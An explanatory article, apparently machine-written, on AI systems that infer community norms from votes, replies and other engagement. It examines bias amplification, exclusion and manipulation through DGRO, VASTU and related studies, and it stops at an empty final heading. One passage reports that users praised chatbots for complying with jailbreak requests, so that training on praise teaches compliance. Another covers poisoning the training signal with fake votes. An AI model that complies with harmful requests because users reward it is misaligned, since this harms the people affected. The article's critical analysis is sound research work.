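# Bias amplification, exclusion and manipulation when AI systems learn norms from community behaviour

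## What it means to learn norms from community behaviour

Some AI systems learn what a community finds acceptable by observing its members instead of asking them. They learn from what people post, upvote, answer and share, and from what moderators keep or remove. Recommender systems, which choose the posts each user sees, have worked roughly this way for years. Companies train moderation filters on past removals, and researchers now tune language models on similar records of community behaviour to write replies that fit a particular forum. These systems can exaggerate what the dominant group does (bias amplification), miss people whose judgements are never recorded (exclusion), or learn from records that someone has rigged (manipulation).

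Gerard and Volkova (2026) point out in *Density-Guided Response Optimization* that a question about weight loss calls for different responses in a medical advice forum and in a peer-support community, although the underlying facts are the same. Suppose someone has eaten very little for two weeks, has stopped losing weight and asks what to do next. On the medical forum, a proper reply might ask about medication and past illness, warn against eating so little without supervision and recommend a doctor. In the support group, the same text could come across as a lecture. A proper reply there might begin with sympathy and then describe the writer's own bad two weeks; *Social support in an Internet weight loss community* lists anonymity and non-judgmental exchanges among the things that members of one such group valued. Neither forum needs a written rule about this. A system that has to answer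 in both must work out the difference from a few years of each forum's old threads, along with the votes, answers and removals.

The system has to learn norms, which are shared standards of what members ought to do, as distinct from what they often do. The two are easy to confuse in a log of old posts. Most members of the support group may post in the evening, and most may also refrain from telling others that they lack willpower. But nobody minds a post at noon, while a remark about willpower gets downvotes or silence, or a moderator deletes it. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) treats norms as standards that a group upholds by sanctioning whoever breaks them. Online communities often do this by removing or ignoring a post without explanation, the paper adds, so the log often records the penalty but not the rule that was broken.

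Human newcomers face the same problem. Park, Li and colleagues (2024), in *ValueScope*, describe social norms as mostly unwritten rules that are hard to grasp without first-hand experience of the community. Gürkan and Suchow (2022), in *Learning and enforcing a cultural consensus in online communities*, say that members learn norms by watching others, reading codes of conduct and getting feedback. The feedback comes from ordinary members through votes and comments (decentralised moderation) or from moderators (centralised moderation). Gürkan and Suchow study two Reddit forums, r/truerateme and r/rateme, where people post pictures of their faces and strangers rate them from 0 to 10. r/truerateme enforces a defined rating scale with strict moderation, while r/rateme is more a place for subjective impressions. A rating of 8 that passes without comment in r/rateme could bring a warning in r/truerateme.

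### The acceptance signals

An acceptance signal is any trace of behaviour that a system treats as approval. The table lists the common ones, along with removal, which it treats as disapproval.

| Signal | What the system records | Who leaves the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | Upvotes, downvotes, likes | Members who bother to vote |
| Replies | Whether a post draws answers, and how far the thread runs | Members who write |
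| Shares | Retweets, reposts | Members who pass the post on |
| Persistence | The post is still visible | Moderators, who approved it or never looked at it |
| Removal | The post has gone | Moderators, platform staff, automatic tools |

A system's choice of signal depends largely on what the platform offers. Gerard and Volkova used replies and retweets on Twitter, upvotes and comment depth on Reddit, replies and thread continuation on specialist forums, and likes and reposts on VKontakte, a Russian-language network similar to Facebook. Persistence is probably the vaguest signal in the table, because posts that a moderator approved and posts that no moderator ever reviewed both stay up, a distinction Samory draws in *On Positive Moderation Decisions*. None of these signals amounts to endorsement, a member's considered judgement that something is right or appropriate. People also reply to posts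 they detest, for example.

Researchers still have to turn the traces of community behaviour into a number. Park and colleagues subtract downvotes from upvotes and train a model to predict the result for any comment. To test whether a community likes a particular property, they have a language model rewrite a comment with only that property changed, then compare the predicted scores of the two versions. In their illustration, "ty!" has a predicted score of 2 and "thank you" a score of 5, so they attribute the 3-point difference to the more formal wording.

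### The systems that learn from them

The most familiar learners are recommenders. X published the code of its feed ranking in January 2026, as PPC Land reported. According to X, one model predicts how likely a user is to engage with a post in each of several ways, and a weighted sum of the predictions decides the post's rank. In simplified form:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(share) + …

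Here P is a predicted probability, and each w is the weight given to that kind of engagement. X also says that it has removed every hand-engineered feature and most heuristics, so the system relies almost entirely on users' engagement history.

A moderation classifier, such as Reddit's harassment filter, sorts posts into acceptable and unacceptable ones. A Reddit help page quoted by Android Authority in 2024 says that the company trains the filter's language model on moderators' actions and on content that its internal tools and enforcement teams have removed. Reddit's newer Rules Hub instead applies each forum's written rules. *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (Horne, 2026) reports that a language model judges whether a post violates the intent of those rules, and that moderators decide whether the tool flags suspect posts for review or removes them at once. The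 tool may misread a rule, but it does not have to infer the rule from past behaviour.

Developers also tune language models on feedback. When OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model in April 2025, it added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks of ChatGPT users. Gerard and Volkova's method, density-guided response optimization, scores a reply by how closely it resembles replies the community has already accepted in similar contexts, without using such clicks.

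That resemblance is measured with embeddings, which are lists of numbers, often several hundred long, that represent texts so that similar texts lie close together. A good embedding model places "Eat a little more" and "maybe add some snacks" near each other even though they have no words in common.

Preference learning means training a model on comparisons or ratings so that it produces the kind of output people preferred. A typical data point is a pair of replies to the same question, with a mark on the one somebody liked better.

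A reward model predicts how strongly people would prefer a response. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to a large set of people's comparisons of responses, then train the language model to write replies that score highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a later method, trains the language model directly on these comparisons, without a separate reward model.

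### Why developers do not simply ask

Both RLHF and DPO normally need people to label the pairs. A large company can pay for this labelling, but a volunteer forum with a few thousand members generally cannot, and nobody else has much reason to pay for it.

A second difficulty is that hired annotators come from outside the community. Gerard and Volkova warn that outsiders who define "appropriate" behaviour for a community risk misrepresenting it. An annotator who has never spent time in a support group could easily mark down the reply with the personal story and prefer the one that reads like a leaflet. Writing the norms out as instructions doesn't fully solve the problem either. As Wynn and colleagues describe them, norms cover almost every kind of behaviour, change quickly and are often arbitrary, like dress codes and greetings, so nobody could derive them from general principles.

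The remaining option is to ask the members themselves to label replies, which may do harm in sensitive communities. For eating-disorder support groups, Gerard and Volkova mention problems of consent and the possibility that labelling could re-traumatise people. They do not measure this second risk, but it is plausible for someone who has to rate fifty replies about purging. Learning from old posts does not solve the consent problem, because a member who would refuse to label replies about her own illness has not agreed to let her past conversations be used for the same purpose. Gerard and Volkova ask for transparency about the use of community data, a way to opt out where feasible, and consultation before anyone deploys such a system in a mental-health forum.

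### Telling the three risks apart

An invented example makes the risks easier to separate. A weight-loss forum has 1,000 members, 700 in group A and 300 in group B. When somebody reports a setback, all members of group A think a proper reply is direct, naming the mistake and saying what to change. Those in group B all prefer a gentle reply that encourages first and gives advice only on request. Each member who votes casts one vote for the kind of reply they endorse.

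Three percentages are enough to follow what happens: the share of members who endorse direct replies (m, here 70 per cent), the share of the acceptance signal that favours direct replies (s), and the share of the system's replies that are direct (q).

Bias amplification means that the learned norm, or the system's output, is more skewed towards one group than the signal it learned from. If all 1,000 members vote, s is 70 per cent. A system that writes direct replies 70 per cent of the time matches that signal, while one that writes only direct replies exceeds it by 30 points. Gerard and Volkova use amplification of community biases more loosely, to include reproducing harmful norms already in the data. Reproduction can do a lot of damage, but it leaves q equal to s, so a developer would look for its cause in the community rather than in the learning method.

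Exclusion means that the judgement of some members is missing from the signal, or counts for less than their share of the community. If everyone in A votes but only 100 members of B do, the votes split 700 to 100 and s rises to 87.5 per cent. A system that reproduces this split exactly does not exaggerate it, but has still learned nothing from the 200 members who didn't vote. Gerard and Volkova include silent readers and departed members among those who contribute nothing to the signal. Exclusion can also leave s unchanged. If half of each group stays silent, the votes split 350 to 150 and s is still 70 per cent, even though 500 members are missing.

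Manipulation means deliberately altering the signal to change what the system learns. If everyone votes again and one person runs 500 fake accounts that favour gentle replies, the count becomes 700 to 800, s falls to about 47 per cent, and the minority's preference wins. Manipulation can shift the result in either direction, and it does not require fake accounts. If a few hundred real members of A vote on far more threads than anyone else because they enjoy it, they outweigh the others, which is exclusion. It becomes manipulation if they agree in a private chat to vote this way to train the system, though the vote counts may be identical.

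| Case | Votes for direct | Votes for gentle | Signal (s) | Output (q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No failure | 700 | 300 | 70% | 70% |
| Amplification only | 700 | 300 | 70% | 100% |
| Exclusion only | 700 | 100 | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Manipulation only | 700 | 800, of which 500 fake | 47% | 47% |
| All three | 900, of which 200 fake | 100 | 90% | 100% |

Bias has been amplified if the output is more lopsided than the signal. Members have been excluded if their votes are missing from the signal or outweighed in it, which can be checked by comparing the people behind the signal with the whole membership. Manipulation has occurred if anyone tried to steer the system. The same event can involve more than one of these problems. For example, trolls who drive members of B off the forum so that the system stops learning from them are manipulating it by excluding them.

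Some of these checks are much harder than others. The system's operator has both s and q and can compare them in an afternoon. Learning m requires asking the members, which the approach was meant to avoid. Fake votes are not labelled, so an operator who finds none cannot be sure there were none.

The last row of the table shows one system with all three failures. Only 100 members of B vote, which raises the signal from 70 to 87.5 per cent. Somebody then adds 200 fake votes for direct replies, which raises it to 90. The system always chooses the more popular kind of reply, so 100 per cent of its replies are direct. The number of points attributed to each failure depends partly on the order of counting, because the fake votes would have added 5 points instead of 2.5 if everyone had voted. If an operator found and deleted every fake account, the signal would return to 87.5 per cent, but the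 system would still write only direct replies because they would still be more popular.

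## How acceptance is turned into a training signal

Preference learning needs ranked pairs of replies, but a forum's archive consists of single replies, each with some votes or answers attached. Density-guided response optimization (DGRO), which Gerard and Volkova published in March 2026, produces ranked pairs without anyone having to label them. It assumes that the replies a community keeps accepting resemble one another, so that a new reply similar to many of them is probably acceptable too.

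### Scoring a reply by its neighbours

The method has five steps.

1. An embedding model computes an embedding for every past context (the question, or the conversation so far) and for every reply. Gerard and Volkova use a general-purpose sentence encoder called all-mpnet-base-v2.
2. For a new context, a search finds the k past contexts whose embeddings lie nearest to it. In the main experiments k is 150.
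3. A kernel density estimate measures how tightly the accepted replies from those 150 contexts surround each candidate reply.
4. The candidate with the higher density becomes the preferred member of a pair, and the other becomes the dispreferred one.
5. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on the pairs.

The score in the third step is

log p(x | h, c) ∝ log [ (1 / |B(h)|) × Σ K_σ(x, x_j) ], summed over every j in B(h)

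Here x is the embedding of the candidate reply, h is the context and c is the community. B(h) is the set of nearest past contexts, |B(h)| is their number, and x_j is the embedding of the accepted reply from context j. K_σ is the kernel, a function that equals 1 when two embeddings coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Gerard and Volkova choose the radial basis function kernel, which in its usual form is

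K_σ(x, x_j) = exp( −‖x − x_j‖² / 2σ² )

where ‖x − x_j‖ is the distance between the two embeddings. The bandwidth σ determines how far away a reply can lie and still count as a neighbour. The median heuristic, a common rule of thumb, sets σ to the median distance between points in the data.

This example returns to the weight-loss forum, with k reduced to 5, σ set to 1 and all distances invented. Four of the five accepted replies are direct and one is gentle. The system has to rank a new direct reply against a new gentle one.

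| Accepted reply | Distance to direct candidate | Kernel value | Distance to gentle candidate | Kernel value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, no. 1 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 2.0 | 0.14 |
| Direct, no. 2 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 2.0 | 0.14 |
| Direct, no. 3 | 1.0 | 0.61 | 2.5 | 0.04 |
| Direct, no. 4 | 1.0 | 0.61 | 3.0 | 0.01 |
| Gentle | 3.0 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.88 |
| Average | | 0.60 | | 0.24 |

The direct candidate wins by 0.60 to 0.24. The gentle candidate is just as close to a reply the community accepted, but it has only one such reply nearby. A minority's style can lose every comparison this way.

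Restricting the estimate to similar contexts matters because a reply can be typical of a forum and still wrong for a particular post. "Congratulations, keep going!" may be one of the most common replies in a weight-loss group, so a density estimate over the whole archive would give it a high score even under a post about a relapse. An estimate over the 150 nearest contexts compares it mainly with replies to other posts about relapses.

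### Training on the pairs

DPO works with two copies of a language model. One stays frozen, and training changes the other. For each pair, the training program minimises

loss = −log S( β [ log π(y⁺ | h) / π₀(y⁺ | h) − log π(y⁻ | h) / π₀(y⁻ | h) ] )

where y⁺ is the preferred reply and y⁻ the dispreferred one, π is the probability of a reply under the changing model, π₀ is its probability under the frozen copy, β is a constant that controls how far the two may drift apart, and S is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the preferred reply becomes more probable than it was at the start and the dispreferred one less so.

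This formula does not include the densities themselves. Once the ranking step has made a pair, DPO treats densities of 0.60 and 0.24 exactly like densities of 0.31 and 0.30. It also has no way to account for both replies being bad.

Gerard and Volkova give an example of that last problem from an eating-disorder community. Someone wrote that reputable compounding pharmacies were selling semaglutide, a weight-loss drug, during a shortage, and a member replied that nobody could guarantee the product's safety. The two machine-written candidate replies were a muddled question from a supposed pharmacist and a definition of the keto diet. The definition had nothing to do with the post, but it got the higher density and became the preferred reply.

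They attribute such cases to noise, because both candidates lie far from anything the community has accepted. The kernel makes the problem harder to spot because its logarithm falls with the square of the distance, so the same small difference in distance produces a larger difference in log density when the candidates are further out. With σ at 1 and a single accepted reply, candidates at distances 0.5 and 0.6 differ by about 0.06 in log density, while candidates at 5.0 and 5.1 differ by about 0.5. A developer who kept only the pairs with a wide margin could therefore keep some of the worst pairs. Requiring a minimum density for the winner would be a safer filter.

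### Tests on Reddit votes

To test whether density agrees with people's preferences, Gerard and Volkova used the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), which holds about 385,000 pairs of Reddit comments, each pair answering the same post. The dataset's builders labelled the pairs using votes instead of annotators. They treated a comment as preferred if it had the higher score (upvotes minus downvotes, plus one) and was posted later than the other. Earlier comments have more time to collect votes, so a later comment with a higher score presumably got it because readers preferred it.

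The reference pool contained all comments from the training portion, without their labels. For each pair in the test portion, the program checked whether the comment with the higher density also had the higher score. Guessing would be right half the time. The table gives the share of correct answers for density over nearby contexts (local), density over 1,000 random comments (global), and a reward model trained on the labels.

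| Subreddit | Global density | Local density | Supervised reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/askhr | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| r/askbaking | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| r/askculinary | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| r/askhistorians | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| r/changemyview | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| r/asksocialscience | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| r/asksciencefiction | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.72 |

Local density is right 64 per cent of the time on average across the seven forums, compared with 72 per cent for the reward model, so it achieves roughly two thirds of the reward model's advantage over guessing. That is a good result for a method that uses no labels, but it varies widely between forums. Density nearly matches the reward model in r/askhistorians but is only 7 points better than chance in r/askculinary. Swapping the encoder for either of two others changed the figures by no more than 2 points. The paper's text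 differs slightly from these results. It gives a range of 58 to 72 per cent and names five forums, two of which (r/legaladvice and r/explainlikeimfive) are missing from the results.

Gerard and Volkova also report a nearest-neighbour baseline, which finds the 150 most similar posts and predicts their most common label. It scored between 0.49 and 0.58, and they conclude that finding similar examples is not enough without modelling how the replies are distributed. But an SHP label only records whether the preferred comment is listed as A or B, and Stanford randomised that order. If the baseline used the labels unchanged, it was trying to predict a random order and could hardly have done better. The comparison between local and global density is much more informative, and it favours local density in all seven forums, though by only 3 points in r/askhr.

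Density was also more accurate where Reddit users agreed more. Gerard and Volkova measured agreement by the ratio SHP records between the two scores in each pair. They sorted the pairs into bins by this ratio and found a rank correlation of 0.48 between agreement and accuracy across all forums. Within single forums, the correlation reached 0.90 (r/asksciencefiction) and was statistically significant in four of the seven, although they report five in a caption.

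They take the rise in accuracy with agreement as evidence that density captures real structure in the community's judgement, arguing that a fixed bias towards certain replies would be equally accurate at every level of agreement. That argument is doubtful. If density only favoured longer comments, and voters mildly favoured them too, its accuracy would still rise with agreement, because chance would decide fewer of the pairs with lopsided scores. Stanford notes that strongly held preferences are generally easier to predict, and therefore recommends reporting any model's accuracy as a curve.

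Gerard and Volkova also tested density as a replacement for human labels in DPO. They trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, once on the true SHP pairs and once on pairs ranked by density. They then counted how often each version gave the higher average probability per token to the comment Reddit users had preferred. The density version recovered "a substantial fraction" of the fully supervised version's accuracy. Four other models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, came within 0.6 points of Pythia's result.

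### What the reference pool contained

The method is defined for a pool of accepted replies, but the pool in the SHP experiments contained both preferred and non-preferred comments. Density therefore measured how typical a comment was of those posted in similar threads, whether or not those comments were preferred.

All of these comments could be considered accepted in a weaker sense. The Stanford researchers included only comments with a score of at least 2, meaning that upvotes outnumbered downvotes, and left out comments by deleted users. Even the less preferred comments had some approval and were still visible when the researchers collected them. If that counts as acceptance, the experiment compares accepted comments with others that did even better. It then contains hardly any rejected replies, so it cannot test the claim that rejected content falls into sparse regions of the embedding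 space.

The experiment still shows that, among comments that Reddit users liked at least a little, the more typical one usually has more votes. A developer could build on that, though what is typical need not be right. The experiment doesn't show whether knowing what the community accepted helps predict votes beyond what typicality already predicts. Building one pool from the winners and another of equal size from the losers would settle much of this. If the losers' pool predicted the votes just as well, the information about acceptance would not be improving the predictions.

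The same uncertainty arises in forums without labels, for which Gerard and Volkova state no threshold for the upvotes, replies or shares that count as acceptance. What the density measures depends on whether the pool included posts with one upvote, or posts with forty angry replies.

### Tests in communities without labels

DGRO is intended for communities without labelled data. Gerard and Volkova applied it to eating-disorder support groups on Reddit (about 9.2 million posts), specialist forums (1.6 million) and Twitter (43,000), and to VKontakte (VK) groups that document an ongoing conflict (8.3 million). They compared the resulting model with an off-the-shelf instruction-following model, a model given examples of community posts in its prompt (in-context learning), and a model trained to imitate the community's posts without ranking them (supervised fine-tuning).

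Three commercial language models (GPT-5-nano, Claude-4.5-Haiku and Gemini-2.5-Flash) each judged every comparison three times, with the order of the replies shuffled. The criteria were relevance to the prompt and the community's norms, and authenticity, meaning a match with the community's tone and way of interacting. The table shows how often the DGRO reply won.

| Community | Against off-the-shelf model | Against in-context learning | Against supervised fine-tuning |
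|---|---|---|---|
| Eating disorders, Reddit | 75.4% | 65.8% | 53.8% |
| Eating disorders, forums | 72.2% | 64.1% | 57.6% |
| Eating disorders, Twitter | 76.1% | 66.3% | 56.9% |
| Conflict documentation, VK | 80.7% | 59.9% | 55.3% |

The last column matters most because it shows the comparison with supervised fine-tuning, which learns from the same posts and lacks only the ranking by density. The advantage there is small, and for the Reddit groups it is also uncertain, because the paper's text gives 58.8 per cent and its table gives 53.8. One figure is presumably a typing error. The text reports significance at p < 0.001, which fits the higher figure, since 53.8 per cent with the table's margin of error of 3.1 points would give a p-value of roughly 0.02. Nothing else in the paper shows which figure is correct.

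To check the language-model judges, Gerard and Volkova had three domain experts per community assess 200 examples, 50 from each community. The experts agreed only moderately with one another, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.46 (1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance). Gerard and Volkova found that the models' combined verdict matched the experts' majority in 78.4 per cent of cases, and they conclude that the models are as reliable as one more human annotator.

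In this check, the experts compared a machine-written reply with a real post from the community, but the win rates in the table come from comparing two machine-written replies. Telling a member's post from a small model's imitation is probably easier than choosing between two imitations. If the experts usually preferred the real posts, a judge that always picked the real post would often have agreed with them. The 78 per cent agreement therefore gives limited support to a result as narrow as 53.8 against 46.2.

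### The risks in the paper are arguments

Gerard and Volkova discuss bias amplification, exclusion and manipulation. They warn, for instance, that DGRO reproduces any misinformation a community accepts, and that coordinated voting could poison the training signal. They advise against using DGRO across a whole platform and recommend human supervision for communities that are small, polarised or changing fast. These risks follow plausibly from how the method works, but none of their experiments measures them.

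The win rates could not have shown amplification, because a judge who sees one pair of replies at a time cannot tell that a style has disappeared. In the invented forum, a model that wrote only direct replies would sound authentic in every comparison. To notice that the gentle replies were missing, someone would have to count the styles across a few hundred outputs and compare the counts with the archive.

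The paper's closest evidence on exclusion or manipulation is a two-dimensional plot of 1,000 responses from the eating-disorder forums. Gerard and Volkova observe that the DGRO outputs spread among the real posts without collapsing into a narrow cluster, which is mildly reassuring, but they present the plot only as an illustration. Measuring exclusion would require a survey of members who rarely post, and measuring manipulation would require an experiment that adds fake approval to the training data and retrains the model. Both seem feasible, since the method runs on a 2.8-billion-parameter model.

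### Training on the votes themselves

DGRO infers approval from position in embedding space. Where votes exist, a developer can instead train a model to predict them. To test how well this works, Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *VASTU*, assembled 75,000 comments written between May 2016 and February 2017 in 15 subreddits. Within each subreddit, they labelled a comment valued if its net score was above the 95th percentile and not valued if it was below the 70th. They excluded comments in between, along with removed or deleted ones.

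They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen valued comment above a randomly chosen comment from the other class. Random guessing would score 0.50. The best model, the text classifier ModernBERT, trained separately for each forum, reached 0.74. Two small language models with 4 billion parameters reached 0.70 and 0.71 after fine-tuning when their input also included the comment being replied to. The best result from prompting alone was 0.62, from GPT-4o with a description of the forum and the preceding comment.

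With plain prompts, the large models missed over 80 per cent of the comments the communities valued. More elaborate prompts cut that share by nearly 30 percentage points. Goyal and colleagues read 150 of GPT-4o's mistakes and found that the model often rejected short, witty or mildly profane comments as low effort or unprofessional. In gaming forums it labelled inside jokes irrelevant. It also approved comments that sounded authoritative but would not have satisfied a forum of experts such as r/AskHistorians. A simple rule that treated the least toxic comments as the most valued scored 0.45, worse than chance.

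These errors also cast some doubt on the DGRO win rates, because they come from the judgements of prompted language models. One of the judges, GPT-5-nano, belongs to the same family as GPT-5-mini, which performed worst of the prompted models that Goyal and colleagues tested. The tasks differ, and three judges together may do better than one. Still, a judge that favours polished, effortful replies could easily misclassify them as authentic.

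Goyal and colleagues conclude that recognising what a community values requires training on that community. Their comparison of trained and prompted models clearly supports this. The evidence that each forum needs its own model is weaker, because a single ModernBERT trained on all 15 forums scored 0.73, just 0.01 below the average of the separate models.

Training on votes assumes that the community values comments with high net scores. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that visibility, timing and bandwagon effects also raise scores. SHP at least corrects for timing by requiring the higher-scoring comment in each pair to be the later one. VASTU's percentile cut-offs make no such correction, so a thoughtful comment posted after everyone had left the thread may count as not valued. Both datasets lack removed comments, so a model trained on either learns to separate popular comments from less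 popular ones but gets almost no examples of what the community does not tolerate.

### Learning from the behaviour of whole populations

In *ALPHA*, an AAAI conference paper, Bhattacharyya, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) use data on which groups of Americans saw which ads on Facebook, Instagram and Meta's other platforms. This signal is much less direct than votes, which at least concern the comment being judged. They collected about 1.5 million ads from Meta's public library, which breaks down each ad's audience by state, age and gender. They divided these figures by census population and treated the result as a measure of interest. If an ad reaches unusually many people in Utah for the state's size, they infer that Utahns care about what it advertises.

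From this they built 50 million training examples. Some train a language model to predict which group an ad will appeal to most, others to write an ad for a given group, adapt one group's ad for another, or make a weak ad more effective. This stage of training included no surveys, yet the trained models came closer than the original chat models to the answers Americans give in polls. On a benchmark of 14,554 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, the representativeness score rose from 83.61 to 85.15 for the smallest model and from 85.08 to 86.65 for the largest. These gains are modest, and the ads may not account for all of them, because the training mix also included ordinary chat data and a second behavioural dataset.

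The method treats seeing an ad as interest in it, and interest as a clue to opinion. Bhattacharyya and colleagues name three things that determine who sees an ad: population size, the audience's interests and the advertiser's targeting. The census adjustment corrects only for population size. If a company pays to show ads for running shoes to women under 25, the data will show those women as interested in running shoes, whether or not they are.

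In defence of the approach, they show that groups with similar ad exposure also give similar survey answers. The correlation between the two kinds of similarity is 0.87 for pairs of regions and 0.65 for pairs of age and gender groups. This supports using the data to tell which populations resemble each other, but it does not establish that any particular ad met with approval. A model trained this way would also contain little information about conduct in one forum, where a 30-year-old from Texas may follow different rules from those she follows elsewhere.

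### Spreading a few labels over many examples

The remaining route again relies on people's judgements, but needs only a small number of them. Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, start with up to 500 pairs of replies labelled by members of the target group. They feed each reply to a language model and record the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. A linear probe, which is little more than a weighted sum of these numbers, learns to tell the preferred replies from the others. The probe then labels about 50,000 further pairs, and a method such as DPO trains the language model on them.

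The probe was right on 57 to 62 per cent of pairs in HH-RLHF, a public collection of human comparisons whose annotators agreed with each other only about 63 per cent of the time. It was right on about 75 per cent of pairs in another collection, Nectar. A language model trained on the 50,000 noisy labels beat one trained directly on the 500 real labels in four out of five cases, all but the one with the smallest model. Direct training overtook the probe somewhere between 1,000 and 2,500 real labels. A language model also judged these comparisons between models, and a small evaluation with four human annotators showed the same general pattern.

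Galatolo and Beloucif compared four training methods and found that wrong labels harmed DPO the most. This is a concern for DGRO, which uses standard DPO on density rankings that agreed with Reddit votes only 57 to 72 per cent of the time. Label smoothing, which treats every label as possibly wrong, is a partial remedy. In one test against a model trained on 50,000 real labels, it raised the probe-trained model's share of wins and ties from 37 to 67 per cent, although most of the increase came from ties.

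Galatolo and Beloucif also looked at PRISM, a dataset of preferences from people in many countries. In a model that had only had its initial training on text, the activations for preferred and rejected replies had clearly different centres. In the version its developer had tuned to be a helpful assistant, the difference shrank or vanished, although the same tuning increased it for the more usual datasets. They infer that tuned models are poorly suited to judging preferences outside the mainstream. This is another reason for caution about using three such models to judge what sounds authentic in an eating-disorder group.

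This route starts from judgements that people gave on request, so it doesn't need to assume that upvotes or survival mean approval. It does assume that the people who labelled the 500 pairs represent the community, and that whatever distinguishes their choices also applies to the other 50,000 pairs. If all 500 labels came from group A in the invented forum, the probe would extend A's preference to a hundred times as many pairs. The consent problem also remains, because somebody in the support group still has to read and compare the replies.

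A few hundred labels would be useful even to a developer who prefers DGRO. With 500 pairs labelled by the forum's own members, the developer could measure the density ranking's accuracy to within about 4 percentage points before training a model on it. That is precise enough to distinguish a ranking that is right 60 per cent of the time from chance.

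## Why acceptance is weak evidence of a norm

A ranking that predicted every vote correctly would still only show how people vote. A developer who treats the result as a norm relies on four assumptions:

1. Members act on their judgement, so they upvote, answer or share what they think is right.
2. The platform records those acts faithfully.
3. What a community repeatedly accepts is what its members endorse.
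4. What members endorse is what the system should learn.

All four conditions hold often enough for acceptance to be some evidence of a norm. But the inference is sound only when they all hold at once, and each can fail.

### Acts that do not express a judgement

Twitter's feed is a good place to test whether people engage with what they approve of. In April 2023, its ranking used predictions of ten kinds of engagement, including retweeting, replying and spending at least two minutes on a tweet. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) asked users whether they wanted the tweets that the ranking picked for them.

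The researchers recruited 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension hid the page while it collected the first ten tweets of each user's ranked feed, and the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then saw both sets in random order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The table gives the difference between the ranked and chronological tweets in standard deviations. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

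| Outcome | Ranked minus chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side afterwards | −0.17 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

Users slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, so engagement was some evidence of what they wanted. For political tweets it was misleading, because the ranking selected angrier ones, which users wanted less than those in the chronological feed. Yet Twitter's internal experiments, which Milli and colleagues cite, had found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed. Anyone looking only at usage data would have concluded that users liked the ranked feed better.

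The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than the Twitter users in a national election survey. A bigger limitation is that the audit compares feeds rather than clicks. Twitter may have predicted badly what these people would engage with, in which case the gap would be weaker evidence about their behaviour.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, also looked at users' own engagement. They collected the feeds of 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) in September and October 2024. A language model labelled each post for 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring, and the researchers compared these labels with the values the users said they held. A correlation of 1 means that the two rankings of values match exactly, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other.

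| Type of engagement | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Likes | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Reposts | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Replies | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Likes and reposts modestly reflect people's stated values, but replies hardly do. Epstein and colleagues suspect that people often reply to confront posts they object to, though they say this still needs a causal test. The figures for replies also rest on little data. The researchers had 961 labelled acts of engagement from 149 people, and replies made up 6.8 per cent of such acts, which would be about 65 replies.

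Even so, the result matters for DGRO because Gerard and Volkova counted replies as acceptance on Twitter and in the specialist forums. In a support group, most replies may well be friendly. A developer could check by reading a hundred of them before adding any to the pool.

People also express approval to get something they want. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied remarks such as "Great job!" in two large collections of chatbot conversations, LMSYS and WildChat. From each collection, they compared 1,000 user messages whose answers drew praise with 1,000 chosen at random. The messages that led to praise were slightly more toxic in both collections. When the researchers read them, they found that users tended to praise a model for not refusing an inappropriate request. Many of the LMSYS messages were attempts to get around the model's safety rules,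 known as jailbreaking, and users praised the model to encourage it to continue a harmful task.

Such a user may have no opinion about the quality of the answer. If a developer trains a model to repeat whatever drew praise, the model also learns to comply with similar requests.

These cases are not a reason to dismiss all praise. The differences in toxicity were small, and in WildChat the requests that led to praise were, on average, the best written. The measurement was also rough. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to find the feedback, and in their harder test it correctly classified only 55 per cent of user turns as praise, complaint or neither.

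### What the record leaves out

Members of the Reddit forum r/unpopularopinion are supposed to upvote well-written opinions they consider unpopular and downvote popular ones. *Subreddit r/unpopularopinion* (Eom, Hoang and Oei, 2019) is based on three months of observing the forum and interviews with seven regular users and three moderators. One user upvotes posts he disagrees with if they are reasonably well written. Another did not know the rule and usually upvotes what he agrees with. When a post reaches Reddit's front page, outsiders vote on it too, and most of them do not know the rule. Reddit records the same upvote in every case, and the moderators cannot see who cast it.

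A little algebra shows how much information this destroys. Let p be the share of voters who agree with an opinion, and a the share who upvote whatever they agree with. The rest follow the forum's rule, which for simplicity means that they upvote whatever they disagree with. Then

share of upvotes = a × p + (1 − a) × (1 − p)

Suppose a is 0.6. An opinion that 70 per cent of voters share gets 54 per cent upvotes, and one that 30 per cent share gets 46 per cent. If a is 0.5, both get exactly half. More votes won't tell them apart, because the platform counts every click correctly but doesn't record what the voter meant by it.

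Few forums reverse the meaning of a vote, and ten volunteers are too few to show how common each habit is even in this one. But votes are often ambiguous in milder ways. In the weight-loss forum, an upvote on a post about a relapse could mean "good point", "same here" or "I'm sorry". As VASTU acknowledges, scores also mix opinion with timing and visibility.

### Acceptance without endorsement

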